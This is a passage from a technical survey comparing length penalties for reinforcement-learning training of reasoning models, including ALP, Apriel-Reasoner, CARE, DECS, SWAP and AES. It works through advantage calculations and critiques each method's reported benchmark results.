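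Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, instruction following and function calling. Their penalty begins only near the token limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a rollout longer than 14,000 earns

r = R − λ·(ℓ − 14,000)/2,000

where R is the reward for the task. The weight λ depends on the outcome:

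- For a right answer, λ = ρ^γ, with γ = 1 in the final model.
- For a wrong answer, λ is a fixed number, set to 1 in the final model.
- For a rollout cut off at the limit, λ is always 1.

The cut-off rule stops a model from using up the whole limit with a reduced penalty. It matters mainly when the weight for wrong answers is below 1. Pardinas and colleagues also tried a variant like this, with that weight and γ both set to 0.5.

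The table gives the reward that a 15,000-token rollout loses under each rule.

| Solve rate | ALP, right or wrong | Apriel-Reasoner, right (γ = 1) | Apriel-Reasoner, right (γ = 0.5) | Apriel-Reasoner, wrong (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00015 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00075 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.00135 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

A rollout that reaches 16,000 tokens without finishing loses 1 under Apriel-Reasoner's rule, whatever the solve rate.

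PACE multiplies the length penalty by 1 − cos(πρ/2), where ρ is the solve rate. This weight is 0.01, 0.29 and 0.84 at solve rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so hard problems are almost exempt. CODA ignores length at solve rates between 0.25 and 0.75, penalises long correct answers above that range, and rewards them below it. A correct answer of average length receives a reward of 1.06 at a solve rate of 0.1, 1 at 0.5 and 0.94 at 0.9.

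*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses answer length as the sign of difficulty. A correct answer of ℓ tokens earns a reward of 1 + α/ℓ^γ. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, cutting an answer from 600 to 300 tokens adds 0.068 to the reward, while cutting one from 10,000 to 7,000 adds only 0.008. This method doesn't need a solve rate, but it also gives little extra reward for shortening a 10,000-token answer to an easy problem.

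### How normalisation changes the scaling

ALP's penalty is tiny. At β = 10⁻⁷, even 15,000 tokens on a problem that the model always solves cost only 0.0015. Yet Xiang and colleagues trained with GRPO, which magnifies small differences when every answer in a group has the same outcome. Suppose lengths in a group of 16 have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, and the constant in GRPO's denominator is one millionth, a common choice. An answer that is 2,000 tokens longer than average then loses:

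| Right answers out of 16 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.93 |

In practice, this version of ALP affects length only when all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail. It still adapts to difficulty because easy problems produce many groups where every answer is right, but the solve rate in the formula contributes little to this. On problems that the model always fails, the penalty acts at almost full strength because of the floor of 1/n, which is the opposite of what Xiang and colleagues intended.

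Their own test of β fits this account. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a 4,096-token limit, and at β = 10⁻⁷ its mean response length on MATH-500 fell from 2,804 tokens to 679. With a tenth of that penalty, it still fell to 1,063.

PACE avoids the problem on failed groups because its weight is exactly zero when no answer is right. CODA also avoids it because its length term multiplies the correctness reward.

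Apriel-Reasoner's rule does not fully avoid it. Suppose one of eight rollouts is right at 15,000 tokens, three are wrong and finish before 14,000, and four hit the limit. With GRPO-style normalisation, the advantages are:

| Rollout | Fixed penalty | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 15,000 tokens | +1.61 | +1.94 |
| Wrong, under 14,000 tokens | +0.75 | +0.56 |
| Cut off at 16,000 tokens | −0.96 | −0.91 |

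The scaling gives more credit to the long correct rollout and less to the wrong ones that finished early, but those wrong ones still get a positive advantage. If all seven wrong rollouts had finished before 14,000 tokens, the scaling would change nothing, and the correct one would get +2.65 under either penalty.

### What the scaled penalties achieved

Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with ALP for 100 steps. They stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens during testing:

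| Benchmark | Before training | ALP |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81 (2,326) | 80 (646) |
| OlympiadBench | 47 (3,309) | 51 (2,107) |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22 (3,906) | 24 (2,254) |

The figures are accuracy in per cent, with mean tokens in brackets. The saving on MATH-500 is large, but the AIME result is less reassuring. Before training, the model averaged nearly the full 4,096 tokens on AIME, so it must often have run out before answering. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the same starting model scored 31.1 per cent on AIME 2025 using an average of 8,301 tokens. The ALP results show that the trained model does well within a small budget, but they don't show that it keeps the accuracy the original reaches with a large one.

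Xiang and colleagues also measured the ratio of tokens used on the hardest 30 per cent of problems to those used on the easiest 30 per cent. It was 5.35 for the model trained with ALP and 2.41 for the starting model. But a model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which has no difficulty factor, reached 4.57. The 4,096-token cap also lowers the starting model's ratio by cutting off many of its answers to hard problems.

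The type of reasoning changed as well as its length. ALP's answers were 49 per cent as long as the original model's. Phrases that signal exploration, such as "what if" and "suppose", fell roughly in line with length, to 52 per cent of their original count. Phrases that signal checking fell further, to 34 per cent, and those for backtracking to 38 per cent, so self-correction became rarer per token. These counts don't distinguish needless checks from useful ones.

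*Apriel-Reasoner* has a cleaner comparison, because Pardinas and colleagues trained the same model with the same data and algorithm under both a fixed penalty and a scaled one. They tested with a 32,000-token limit on benchmarks including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed penalty | Scaled penalty |
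|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 (16,600) | 71.7 (11,100) | 78.3 (11,300) |
| GPQA | 68.8 (10,500) | 68.9 (4,500) | 69.8 (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4 (3,500) | 75.6 (1,500) | 77.3 (1,900) |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4 (14,900) | 67.7 (7,000) | 70.8 (7,400) |

The scaled penalty was more accurate on all four but used 2 to 28 per cent more tokens. Much of the saving must be indirect, since a typical MMLU-Pro answer is far too short for either penalty to apply. The model seems to have learned to write shorter answers on longer problems and then done the same here. We don't know how much of the saving came from ordinary training, because there was no run without a length penalty.

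Pardinas and colleagues grouped the 30 AIME problems by how often the model trained with the fixed penalty solved them:

| Solve rate with fixed penalty | Problems | Accuracy, fixed (%) | Accuracy, scaled (%) | Tokens in right answers, fixed | Tokens in right answers, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 6 | 10 | 22 | 21,766 | 23,259 |
| 25% to 50% | 1 | 30 | 80 | 5,499 | 6,310 |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 60 | 88 | 15,192 | 12,320 |
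| 75% and over | 19 | 96 | 94 | 6,170 | 5,818 |

They take the first row as a sign that the scaled penalty preserves reasoning on hard problems. But the six problems in that row account for only about 2.4 points of the overall gain, while the five in the middle account for about 5.4. On the four problems in the 50 to 75 per cent band, right answers became shorter as accuracy rose. Some of the pattern may be chance, because problems on which one model did unusually badly will tend to look better with any other model. The right answers in the hardest band were also longer than the 16,000 tokens allowed in training, so training could not have directly rewarded answers that long.

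A comparison in *CODA* is less favourable to scaling on its own. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several rewards, including a plain length penalty and Adaptive Self-Recovery Reasoning (ASRR), which penalises length more on easier problems:

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length term | 90.9 (722) | 25.8 (9,618) | 19.6 (9,391) |
| Plain length penalty | 91.3 (405) | 22.1 (6,715) | 17.5 (6,298) |
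| ASRR | 92.0 (289) | 22.5 (6,784) | 17.9 (6,315) |
| CODA | 90.5 (168) | 25.4 (8,863) | 20.8 (8,650) |

ASRR scored no higher on AIME than the plain penalty, with responses of almost the same length. CODA kept its accuracy on AIME and used the fewest tokens on GSM8K. The AIME differences amount to about one problem per exam.

### Where length makes a difference

*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer reasoning helps at all on harder problems. The researchers sampled 64 answers per problem from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH-500, and compared each answer's length with the lengths of the correct answers to the same problem.

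On problems that a model solved more than 75 per cent of the time, accuracy was high at almost any answer length. On problems it solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of correct answers and fell for shorter and longer ones. On problems it solved less often, accuracy was low at every length. Other model families showed broadly the same pattern, though less clearly.

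The middle band is small, with 20 to 36 MATH-500 problems and 25 to 82 GSM8K problems for each model, by the study's counts. He and colleagues also excluded problems with fewer than three right answers out of 64, so the curve for the hardest band covers problems solved about 5 to 25 per cent of the time. In that range, a rise from 5 to 10 per cent looks almost flat on a graph but doubles the number of correct solutions. The curves also don't establish cause. A model writes more when it is stuck, so a wrong answer may be long because the model was already failing.

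He and colleagues therefore also trained models with two other rewards, c − ℓ/L to encourage short answers and c + ℓ/L to encourage long ones, with L set to 6,144 tokens. The reward for short answers is the uniform penalty at λ = 1, over three times the strength used in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. It shortened answers to problems of every difficulty. The model became more accurate on many problems that it had solved 25 to 50 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on the hardest problems changed little. He and colleagues suggest that on borderline problems the extra steps often lead the model away from a right answer.

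The short reward also caused trouble later in training. Qwen3-1.7B's answers collapsed in length after about 35 steps, and its accuracy fell. Qwen3-4B's answers shortened at first, then lengthened again because wrong answers grew while right ones kept shrinking, and fewer rollouts reached a final answer. Qwen3-8B was more stable. He et al. conjecture that the pressure to be short damaged the models' ability to complete a solution. In the ablation of Just-Enough Thinking, a length reward on all answers also led to longer output, possibly for the same reason.

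With the long reward, responses soon grew close to the length limit. The share of rollouts that reached an answer fell to about 35 per cent for the smallest model and 40 per cent for the largest, and the models repeated themselves more. One problem defined a#b as a + a/b and asked for 6#2. A late version of the model spent 5,193 tokens on it, considering other readings before returning to the sum 6 + 3 = 9.

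Loops are a predictable result of this reward, because a wrong answer that reaches the length limit earns 1, as much as a very short right answer. Wu and colleagues found that rewarding length in wrong answers made them longer without improving accuracy. None of these runs tested whether rewarding longer searches only when they succeed would help on hard problems.

### CARE's rule

He and colleagues propose measuring directly whether longer answers do better on each problem. Their method, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), sorts a group's rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward is

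r = c + d·ℓ/L

where d is +1 if the longer half is more accurate, −1 if the shorter half is, and 0 if they tie.

In this example with eight rollouts, L is 6,000 to keep the numbers round. The shorter half has one correct answer and the longer half has two, so d = +1.

| Half | Tokens | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 600 | wrong | 0.1 | −1.39 | −0.77 |
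| Shorter | 1,200 | wrong | 0.2 | −1.21 | −0.77 |
| Shorter | 1,800 | right | 1.3 | +0.80 | +1.29 |
| Shorter | 2,400 | wrong | 0.4 | −0.84 | −0.77 |
| Longer | 3,000 | right | 1.5 | +1.16 | +1.29 |
| Longer | 3,600 | right | 1.6 | +1.35 | +1.29 |
| Longer | 4,800 | wrong | 0.8 | −0.11 | −0.77 |
| Longer | 6,000 | wrong | 1.0 | +0.25 | −0.77 |

The update makes the longest rollout more likely, even though it is wrong and used every available token, because wrong answers receive the same length term as right ones. If d were −1, short wrong answers would benefit instead. Multiplying the length term by c would fix this, but He and colleagues do not report trying it.

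A single answer can change the rule's direction. If the 3,000-token answer had been wrong, the halves would have tied and the length term would have been zero. If the 2,400-token answer had also been right, d would have been −1.

Chance often decides the direction in small groups. If length makes no difference and the model solves a problem half the time, the longer and shorter halves will still differ in accuracy in 73 per cent of groups of eight and 80 per cent of groups of 16. These errors cancel out on average, but they still add noise to training. If longer answers really are better, with 60 per cent of them right against 40 per cent of shorter ones, the direction is correct in 59 per cent of groups of eight, tied in 23 per cent and wrong in 17 per cent. With 16 rollouts, the size He and colleagues used, the figures are 72, 14 and 14 per cent.

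He and colleagues report that the direction from eight of the 16 rollouts matched the direction from all 16 in 93 to 95 per cent of cases. Most of those matches are ties, where neither set gave a direction. Where the full group gave a direction, the smaller one agreed about 74 per cent of the time, even though its rollouts made up half of the full group. Together, these percentages imply that at most about a quarter of groups had any length term.

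If every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, the halves tie and d is 0. CARE therefore never produces the full-strength shortening updates that other penalties cause in such groups. This is its main strength, but it also means that CARE puts no direct pressure on length in problems that the model always solves.

The researchers trained all three Qwen3 models on MATH with a 6,144-token limit. They tested them with a 16,384-token limit on AIME 2025, AIME 2026, MATH-500 and the 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. These are the averages:

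| Model | Before training | GRPO, no length term | ALP | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1 (11,586) | 41.2 (9,049) | 42.3 (9,862) | 43.8 (8,154) |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7 (11,078) | 54.8 (7,767) | 54.9 (7,389) | 57.4 (6,907) |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9 (11,200) | 58.6 (8,371) | 58.8 (8,292) | 59.6 (7,707) |

CARE had the highest accuracy and the shortest answers at each model size. Most of the saving over the starting models came from ordinary GRPO, which cut tokens by 30 per cent on Qwen3-4B, compared with 38 per cent for CARE. ALP made little difference here, although Xiang and colleagues report that it halved token use.

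The accuracy gains shrank when He and colleagues repeated the tests with three random seeds. CARE's average lead over GRPO fell from 2.6, 2.6 and 1.0 points to about 1.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The seeds changed only the sampling of answers, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. Scaling the length term by the size of the accuracy gap should have reduced the effect of chance, but this variant had slightly lower average accuracy and used more tokens.

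### A separate budget for each problem

Another way to allow for difficulty is to give each problem its own target length. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) updates such a target during training and applies the penalty only when the model's accuracy on a problem exceeds its earlier accuracy. Problems that the model keeps failing are therefore exempt. Taken literally, the rule also turns the penalty off once earlier accuracy on a problem reaches 100 per cent, since accuracy can't rise any further.

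*The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) tested per-problem budgets on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, starting with eight saved answers to each of 3,000 problems. Correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. With one budget for all problems, all eight answers got the same score on about 52 per cent of problems, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. Setting each budget at the 30th percentile of the lengths of that problem's correct answers reduced this to about 1 per cent. The 1 per cent figure can't count unsolved problems in the ordinary way, because the model failed all eight attempts on 17.4 per cent of the set.

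In training, each budget started at the median length of the problem's right answers. It then moved down towards the earliest point at which the model, if made to answer, would already be right. A long right answer never scored below a wrong one. The results on AMC problems were modest:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Mean reasoning tokens | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 6,280 | |
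| One length penalty for all problems | 80.3 | 5,911 | −5.9% |
| Per-problem budget, best run | 83.0 | 5,996 | −4.5% |
| Per-problem budget, full training set | 79.2 | 6,264 | −0.3% |

The budgets fell by 30 to 60 per cent during training, and shorter correct answers consistently got higher advantages, but the model's answers barely got shorter. Even the plain penalty mostly shortened the longest answers, and the median answer after training with it was 7.7 per cent longer than before. Jayabahu and Adeleke attribute this to the reward, which is a single number for a trace of about 5,000 tokens and so can't indicate where the model should stop.

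Their conclusion that outcome rewards only trim the longest answers is too broad. PACE, which also penalises length through a single reward, cut the same model's MATH-500 answers by 61 per cent without losing accuracy, although a technique that fixes the opening tokens early in training contributed to this result. In the Halt Vector trial even the ordinary penalty had little effect, so the set-up may have been too weak to test any length reward. Still, the per-problem budgets in that trial saved no more than a single penalty applied to all problems.

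### Whether hard problems still need a weaker penalty

The CARE study contradicts the assumption that harder problems always benefit at least as much from extra tokens as easier ones, which weakens the case for rewarding longer answers on the hardest problems. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) rewards them because its model's answers grew longer with difficulty but became shorter again on the hardest problems. It treats this shortening as overconfidence. If accuracy on these problems is low at every length, longer answers may use more compute without being more accurate. CODA's bonus is safer because it goes only to correct answers. Even with this bonus, CODA's AIME answers were about 8 per cent shorter than those from GRPO without a length term, so extra length can't explain its accuracy.

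The study does not show that a full penalty on hard problems is harmless. Its accuracy curves measure models at a single point, but training is meant to change which problems they can solve. If a model solves a problem only once in 16 attempts, after a 6,000-token search, GRPO needs that success to reinforce the solution. A penalty that trains the model to stop at 2,000 tokens on such problems would prevent this. On AIME 2025, both DDCA and Apriel-Reasoner did better when the penalty was scaled by solve rate than when it was not, although each result rests on 30 problems.

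CARE's results are evidence against scaling the penalty smoothly from easy to hard problems. Under ALP's formula or Apriel-Reasoner's, a problem solved half the time gets about half the full penalty, yet He and colleagues found that shorter answers often did better on these problems. The solve rate shows how much room there is for improvement, but not whether longer or shorter answers would bring it. CARE is meant to measure that direction, but its signal is noisier because the difference between two half-groups has twice the standard error of the solve rate.

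A weak penalty on hard problems also protects futile reasoning. In the hardest AIME band, Apriel-Reasoner's wrong answers averaged 27,590 tokens with the scaled penalty and 22,810 with the fixed one, and 78 per cent of its attempts still failed. A problem the model is about to learn and one beyond its ability can both have a low solve rate, so a penalty based on that rate treats them the same way.

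## Penalising only the redundant part of an answer

The penalties so far give each rollout one length score, and the update applies it to every token. But a long correct answer usually contains both the search that found the solution and the checking that followed. In the earlier group of four correct answers, which ranged from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, the longest got an advantage of −1.34. If finding the solution took 7,000 of its tokens, the update discourages that whole search, while reinforcing any rechecking in the shortest answer.

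Several recent methods avoid this by giving different advantages to different tokens in the same rollout. This requires a way to tell useful tokens from useless ones.

### Cutting at the first right answer

*Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Data Scheduling* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proposes DECS, a method that looks for the necessary reasoning prefix, the shortest opening stretch of a trace that reaches the right answer. DECS treats any reasoning after that prefix as redundant.

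To find where the prefix ends, DECS splits the trace at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". A small judge model takes each piece, the problem and the known answer as input, and predicts whether the piece contains a correct final answer. The prefix ends with the first piece that the judge labels as containing one. The judge has 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it on labels that a 72-billion-parameter model produced for 5,000 problems.

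In a right rollout, every token of the prefix earns 1.1, and so does the final answer written after the reasoning. A redundant token earns

r = 1 − 0.1·ℓ/L

where ℓ and L are again the rollout's length and the token limit. Every token in a wrong rollout earns 0. DECS then computes advantages position by position, so it compares token 1,001 of one rollout with token 1,001 of the others. A right rollout that has already ended counts as 1.1.

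The next table applies this to the four right answers, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. I made up the points where the solution first appears in each answer.

| Total tokens | First right answer at | Ordinary length penalty, all tokens | DECS, token 1,001 | DECS, token 3,001 | DECS, token 7,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | +1.34 | −1.73 | ended | ended |
| 4,000 | 2,500 | +0.45 | +0.58 | −0.84 | ended |
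| 6,000 | 3,000 | −0.45 | +0.58 | −1.15 | ended |
| 8,000 | 7,000 | −1.34 | +0.58 | +0.99 | −1.73 |

The shortest answer now gets a negative advantage as soon as it continues past the solution. The longest never gets one during its search.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the first redundant token always gets a negative advantage. Their argument covers only groups in which every answer is right, and even in those groups the formula does not guarantee a negative advantage. If two right answers of 3,000 and 4,000 tokens are both past their solutions but have not ended, the shorter one gets an advantage of +1. The researchers found no such case in the training batches they checked, probably because at least one of the 16 rollouts has usually finished or is still searching.

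The formula also does little in groups that contain wrong answers. Suppose that in the original four rollouts, where A and B are right, A reached its answer at token 1,000 while B was still searching. A's next token gets +0.88 and B's gets +1.12, so the update still reinforces A's rechecking. The pressure to stop therefore comes almost entirely from problems that the model always solves. In those groups, the size of the gap between the two rewards cancels out, just as the penalty weight did, so the strength of the penalty depends on how many such groups are in the batch.

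### The theorem about high-entropy tokens

DECS limits that number because Jiang and colleagues prove that an ordinary length penalty, applied to whole answers, makes high-entropy tokens less likely when every answer in the group is right. These tokens include words like "wait" and "alternatively" that often open a new line of reasoning.

The proof assumes that high-entropy tokens make up a fixed share of every answer, and uses 20 per cent. The four answers then contain 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 of them. Multiplying each count by that answer's advantage and adding up gives

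400(1.34) + 800(0.45) − 1,200(0.45) − 1,600(1.34) ≈ −1,790

The total is negative because the answers with negative advantages are longer and so contain more of these tokens. In general it is −hGσ, where h is the share of high-entropy tokens, G is the number of rollouts and σ is the standard deviation of their lengths. Groups with both right and wrong answers push the other way, since right answers there usually have positive advantages. Across a whole batch, the high-entropy tokens in right answers gain on balance only if

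κσ < C

where κ is the share of problems that the model solves every time and C depends on the rest of the batch.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The sum doesn't depend on entropy, so any type of token that makes up a fixed share of the text also gets a negative total, including digits and full stops. The theorem shows that a length penalty discourages exploration along with everything else, not exploration in particular. It also requires a loss that weights every token in the group equally. Under the original GRPO loss, which divides by length, the sum would be zero.

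### DECS's data schedule and results

DECS starts with few always-solved problems in each batch and adds more as answers become less redundant:

κₜ = κₜ₋₁ + β(Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁)

R is the share of reasoning tokens in correct answers that belong to the necessary prefix. It starts near 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so at the chosen β of 0.2 these problems make up at most about 10 per cent of a batch. DECS discards problems on which every rollout fails.

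The researchers tested two distilled models on seven benchmarks: five in mathematics, one in science (GPQA) and one in programming (LiveCodeBench). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the mean token count in brackets.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5B**, before training | 28.0 (12,202) | 22.9 (12,138) | 45.2 (9,340) |
| GRPO, no length term | 32.8 (8,834) | 25.9 (8,431) | 49.2 (6,814) |
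| DECS | 31.3 (5,550) | 23.8 (4,965) | 47.8 (4,000) |
| **7B**, before training | 50.7 (10,508) | 36.7 (11,096) | 61.6 (7,857) |
| GRPO, no length term | 52.5 (9,011) | 38.5 (9,670) | 63.9 (6,929) |
| DECS | 51.3 (5,277) | 36.4 (5,516) | 62.5 (3,968) |

DECS roughly halved the starting models' token use and slightly raised their accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, it cut tokens by 55 per cent and raised mean accuracy from 68.4 to 69.7 per cent. Ordinary GRPO training raised accuracy about 1.4 points more than DECS did at both model sizes, but DECS's answers were about 40 per cent shorter than GRPO's.

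In an ablation on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the schedule lowered mean accuracy by 1.5 points and hardly changed answer length. Removing the token-level reward instead lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and made answers 28 per cent longer.

The choice of β shows how much depends on the schedule. These are results on AIME 2024:

| β | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0 (7,960) | 57.3 (8,277) |
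| 0.1 | 31.8 (6,876) | 54.2 (7,525) |
| 0.2 | 31.3 (5,550) | 51.3 (5,277) |
| 0.3 | 29.2 (5,497) | 50.0 (5,114) |
| 0.5 | 25.4 (5,019) | 44.0 (4,905) |

Raising β from 0.2 to 0.5 saved fewer than 600 tokens and lowered accuracy by six to seven points. The reward is meant to leave the search unpenalised, yet accuracy on hard problems dropped as the share of easy ones grew. This is probably because the model uses the same words and habits to recheck an easy answer as to search for a hard one, so discouraging them in one place weakens them in the other. The researchers also chose β on AIME 2024, so their result on that benchmark is slightly optimistic.

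### Protecting the opening of a trace

PACE also scales its penalty by solve rate, but it protects useful reasoning without a judge. Feng and colleagues assume that the opening steps matter most, because the rest of the solution builds on them. Early in training, a frozen copy of the original model supplies the first tokens of each rollout, taken where possible from its shortest correct answer to that problem, and the model being trained continues from there. This opening starts at 512 tokens and shrinks steadily to zero over 100 training steps.

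Without this protection, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 52.7 to 45.6 per cent on AIME 2024, from 39.4 to 32.5 on AIME 2025 and from 93.1 to 90.2 on MATH-500. Its answers were also 3 to 16 per cent shorter, so stronger compression overall may explain part of the loss. Removing the scaling by solve rate reduced accuracy more, with MATH-500 falling to 80.2 per cent.

Longer openings are not always better. An opening of 1,024 tokens gave 90.3 per cent on MATH-500, no better than no opening at all. Many MATH-500-style solutions fit within 1,024 tokens, so the opening often contained the answer, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the model learned to copy it.

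### Measuring how much each step helps

A step's position is a crude guide to its usefulness, since some early steps are useless and some late ones are decisive. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model itself to measure each step's contribution. Its method, SWAP, divides a trace into at most 25 steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, SWAP computes the log-probability that the model would give to the known correct answer if the model had to answer at that point. A step's gain is the increase in this log-probability.

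A right answer pays a length penalty only if it is longer than the median right answer in its group. The total penalty is

P = λ(ℓ − median)/median

with λ set to 1. SWAP divides P among the steps in proportion to exp(−gain/τ), so steps that gained little pay most. The constant τ sets how sharply the shares differ. Each step also earns a reward for raising the log-probability above its previous best.

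In the four-rollout example, the correct rollouts A and B are 2,000 and 6,000 tokens long. The median length is 4,000, so B's penalty is 0.5. The table divides B into three long steps and sets τ to 1. The right answer is a single token, and the model assigns it a probability of 5 per cent before any reasoning.

| Part of B | Probability of right answer afterwards | Gain | Penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
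| First 2,000 tokens | 10% | 0.69 | 0.15 | +0.54 |
| Middle 2,000 tokens | 80% | 2.08 | 0.04 | +2.04 |
| Last 2,000 tokens | 80% | 0 | 0.31 | −0.31 |

SWAP normalises these rewards using the group's correct answers. It then gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps, so a redundant ending also lowers the advantage of the useful steps before it. SWAP adds this sum, weighted by 0.3, to the ordinary correctness advantage. Wrong answers get only the correctness advantage.

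Li and colleagues compared several versions on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The last column averages six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 (12,571) | 23.3 (12,247) | 42.3 (9,988) |
| Correctness, penalty on whole answer | 29.8 (6,287) | 21.9 (6,048) | 42.6 (5,146) |
| Correctness and step gains, no penalty | 32.5 (8,027) | 24.4 (7,602) | 45.7 (6,613) |
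| The same, with a static penalty per step | 25.2 (3,264) | 20.6 (2,702) | 42.7 (2,930) |
| The same, with P spread evenly over steps | 32.9 (6,568) | 25.4 (6,163) | 46.3 (5,499) |
| The same, with P divided by gain (SWAP) | 34.0 (4,915) | 23.3 (4,627) | 46.5 (4,367) |

The static penalty produced by far the shortest answers, but both AIME scores fell below their starting level. SWAP's mean accuracy was 3.8 points higher than the static penalty's, but it used about 1,400 more tokens.

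The comparison with the evenly spread penalty most directly tests whether it matters which steps are penalised. SWAP used 21 per cent fewer tokens, but its mean accuracy was only 0.2 points higher. It scored 1.1 points higher on AIME 2024 and 2.1 points lower on AIME 2025, both differences of less than one problem. Directing the penalty at low-gain steps therefore saved tokens without clearly protecting accuracy on hard problems. Most of the accuracy gain was present before any length penalty was added. Some of it may come from ordinary training, which this ablation does not test separately. Li and colleagues did run plain GRPO on Qwen3-14B, where it reached 77.4 per cent with 6,975 tokens, compared with 77.6 per cent with 4,324 tokens for SWAP.

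They also tested whether the gains identify useful steps. They deleted one late step from correct traces and had the model finish again. Deleting a high-gain step lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-gain step.

A second test, which compared the success rates of 16 continuations sampled before and after each step, is less reassuring. Where the model had been succeeding less than a quarter of the time, high-gain steps raised its success rate by 29 points, but low-gain steps still raised it by 14. Low-gain steps added nothing only where the model was already succeeding 50 to 75 per cent of the time. All these traces ended in right answers, which makes every step look more helpful than it would in an average trace. Even so, the difference in what low-gain steps added suggests that the measure misses some productive exploration. Ruling out a wrong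 approach brings a solution closer but may not make the model more confident of the answer.

The size of a step matters too. When SWAP scored single sentences, MATH-500 accuracy fell from 86.5 to 79.3 per cent, and Li and colleagues conclude that such small pieces are hard to score reliably. MUTO, the method in *Think Better, Not Longer* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless works on individual tokens, penalising those that lower the log-probability of the right answer. Across six mathematics benchmarks, it cut token use by 87.1 per cent on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy up 2.3 per cent, and by 80.2 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter one, with accuracy down 0.1 per cent. These savings are much larger than SWAP's. However, MUTO could penalise useful doubts, which can lower the model's confidence before the next steps raise it.

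### Penalising late uncertainty

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, take uncertainty late in a long answer as the sign of waste. Their method, which they call AES, uses the shortest right answer in the group as a reference. It penalises a token only under three conditions:

- The token is in a right answer that is longer than the reference.
- Its position is past the length of the reference.
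- Its entropy is among the highest 10 per cent in that answer.

All other tokens keep their ordinary GRPO advantage. For a token at position t, the penalised advantage is

A − 2η·log(t/T)

where T is the length of the reference and η runs from 0 to 1 according to how long the answer is compared with the other overlong right answers.

In the four-rollout example, A is the reference, so T is 2,000. B is the only overlong right answer, so η is 1. B's ordinary advantage is +1, and its high-entropy tokens keep that value up to position 2,000. Their advantage then falls to +0.19 at token 3,000, −0.39 at 4,000 and −1.20 at 6,000. B's other tokens keep +1 throughout.

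This works well if B found its answer early and then hesitated. But if B tried two failed approaches and found the solution at token 5,000, the rule penalises the points where B changed direction. AES bases the penalty only on A having finished sooner, perhaps by a different method or a lucky guess, and not on where B first reached the answer.

Scaling by η can also treat answers of similar length very differently. If three right answers have 2,000, 5,900 and 6,000 tokens, the 5,900-token answer gets η = 0 and is not penalised, while the 6,000-token answer gets the full penalty. On the other hand, AES subtracts its penalty after normalisation, so the penalty's weight does not cancel when every answer is right.

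To support the rule, Jiang and colleagues split MATH-500 traces into segments at high-entropy points, dropped segments from the end, and had the 7-billion-parameter model answer from the rest. Dropping the last segment removed 26.8 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 92.6 per cent. Dropping the last four removed 67.4 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Late segments are therefore mostly redundant on MATH-500, but the test does not cover AIME, where the model needs long searches more often.

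Training nevertheless gave good results on AIME:

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, AES | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, AES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 27.9 (16,645) | 31.5 (7,401) | 23.1 (16,623) | 24.1 (7,933) |
| 7B | 53.1 (13,107) | 54.9 (7,075) | 37.3 (14,485) | 38.4 (7,209) |

The comparison does not include a run of GRPO without a penalty. In the DECS experiments, GRPO alone raised the same two models' scores on these exams by about two to five points, so ordinary training could account for all of AES's gains. The AES results do show that answers can be about half as long without accuracy falling below the starting level.

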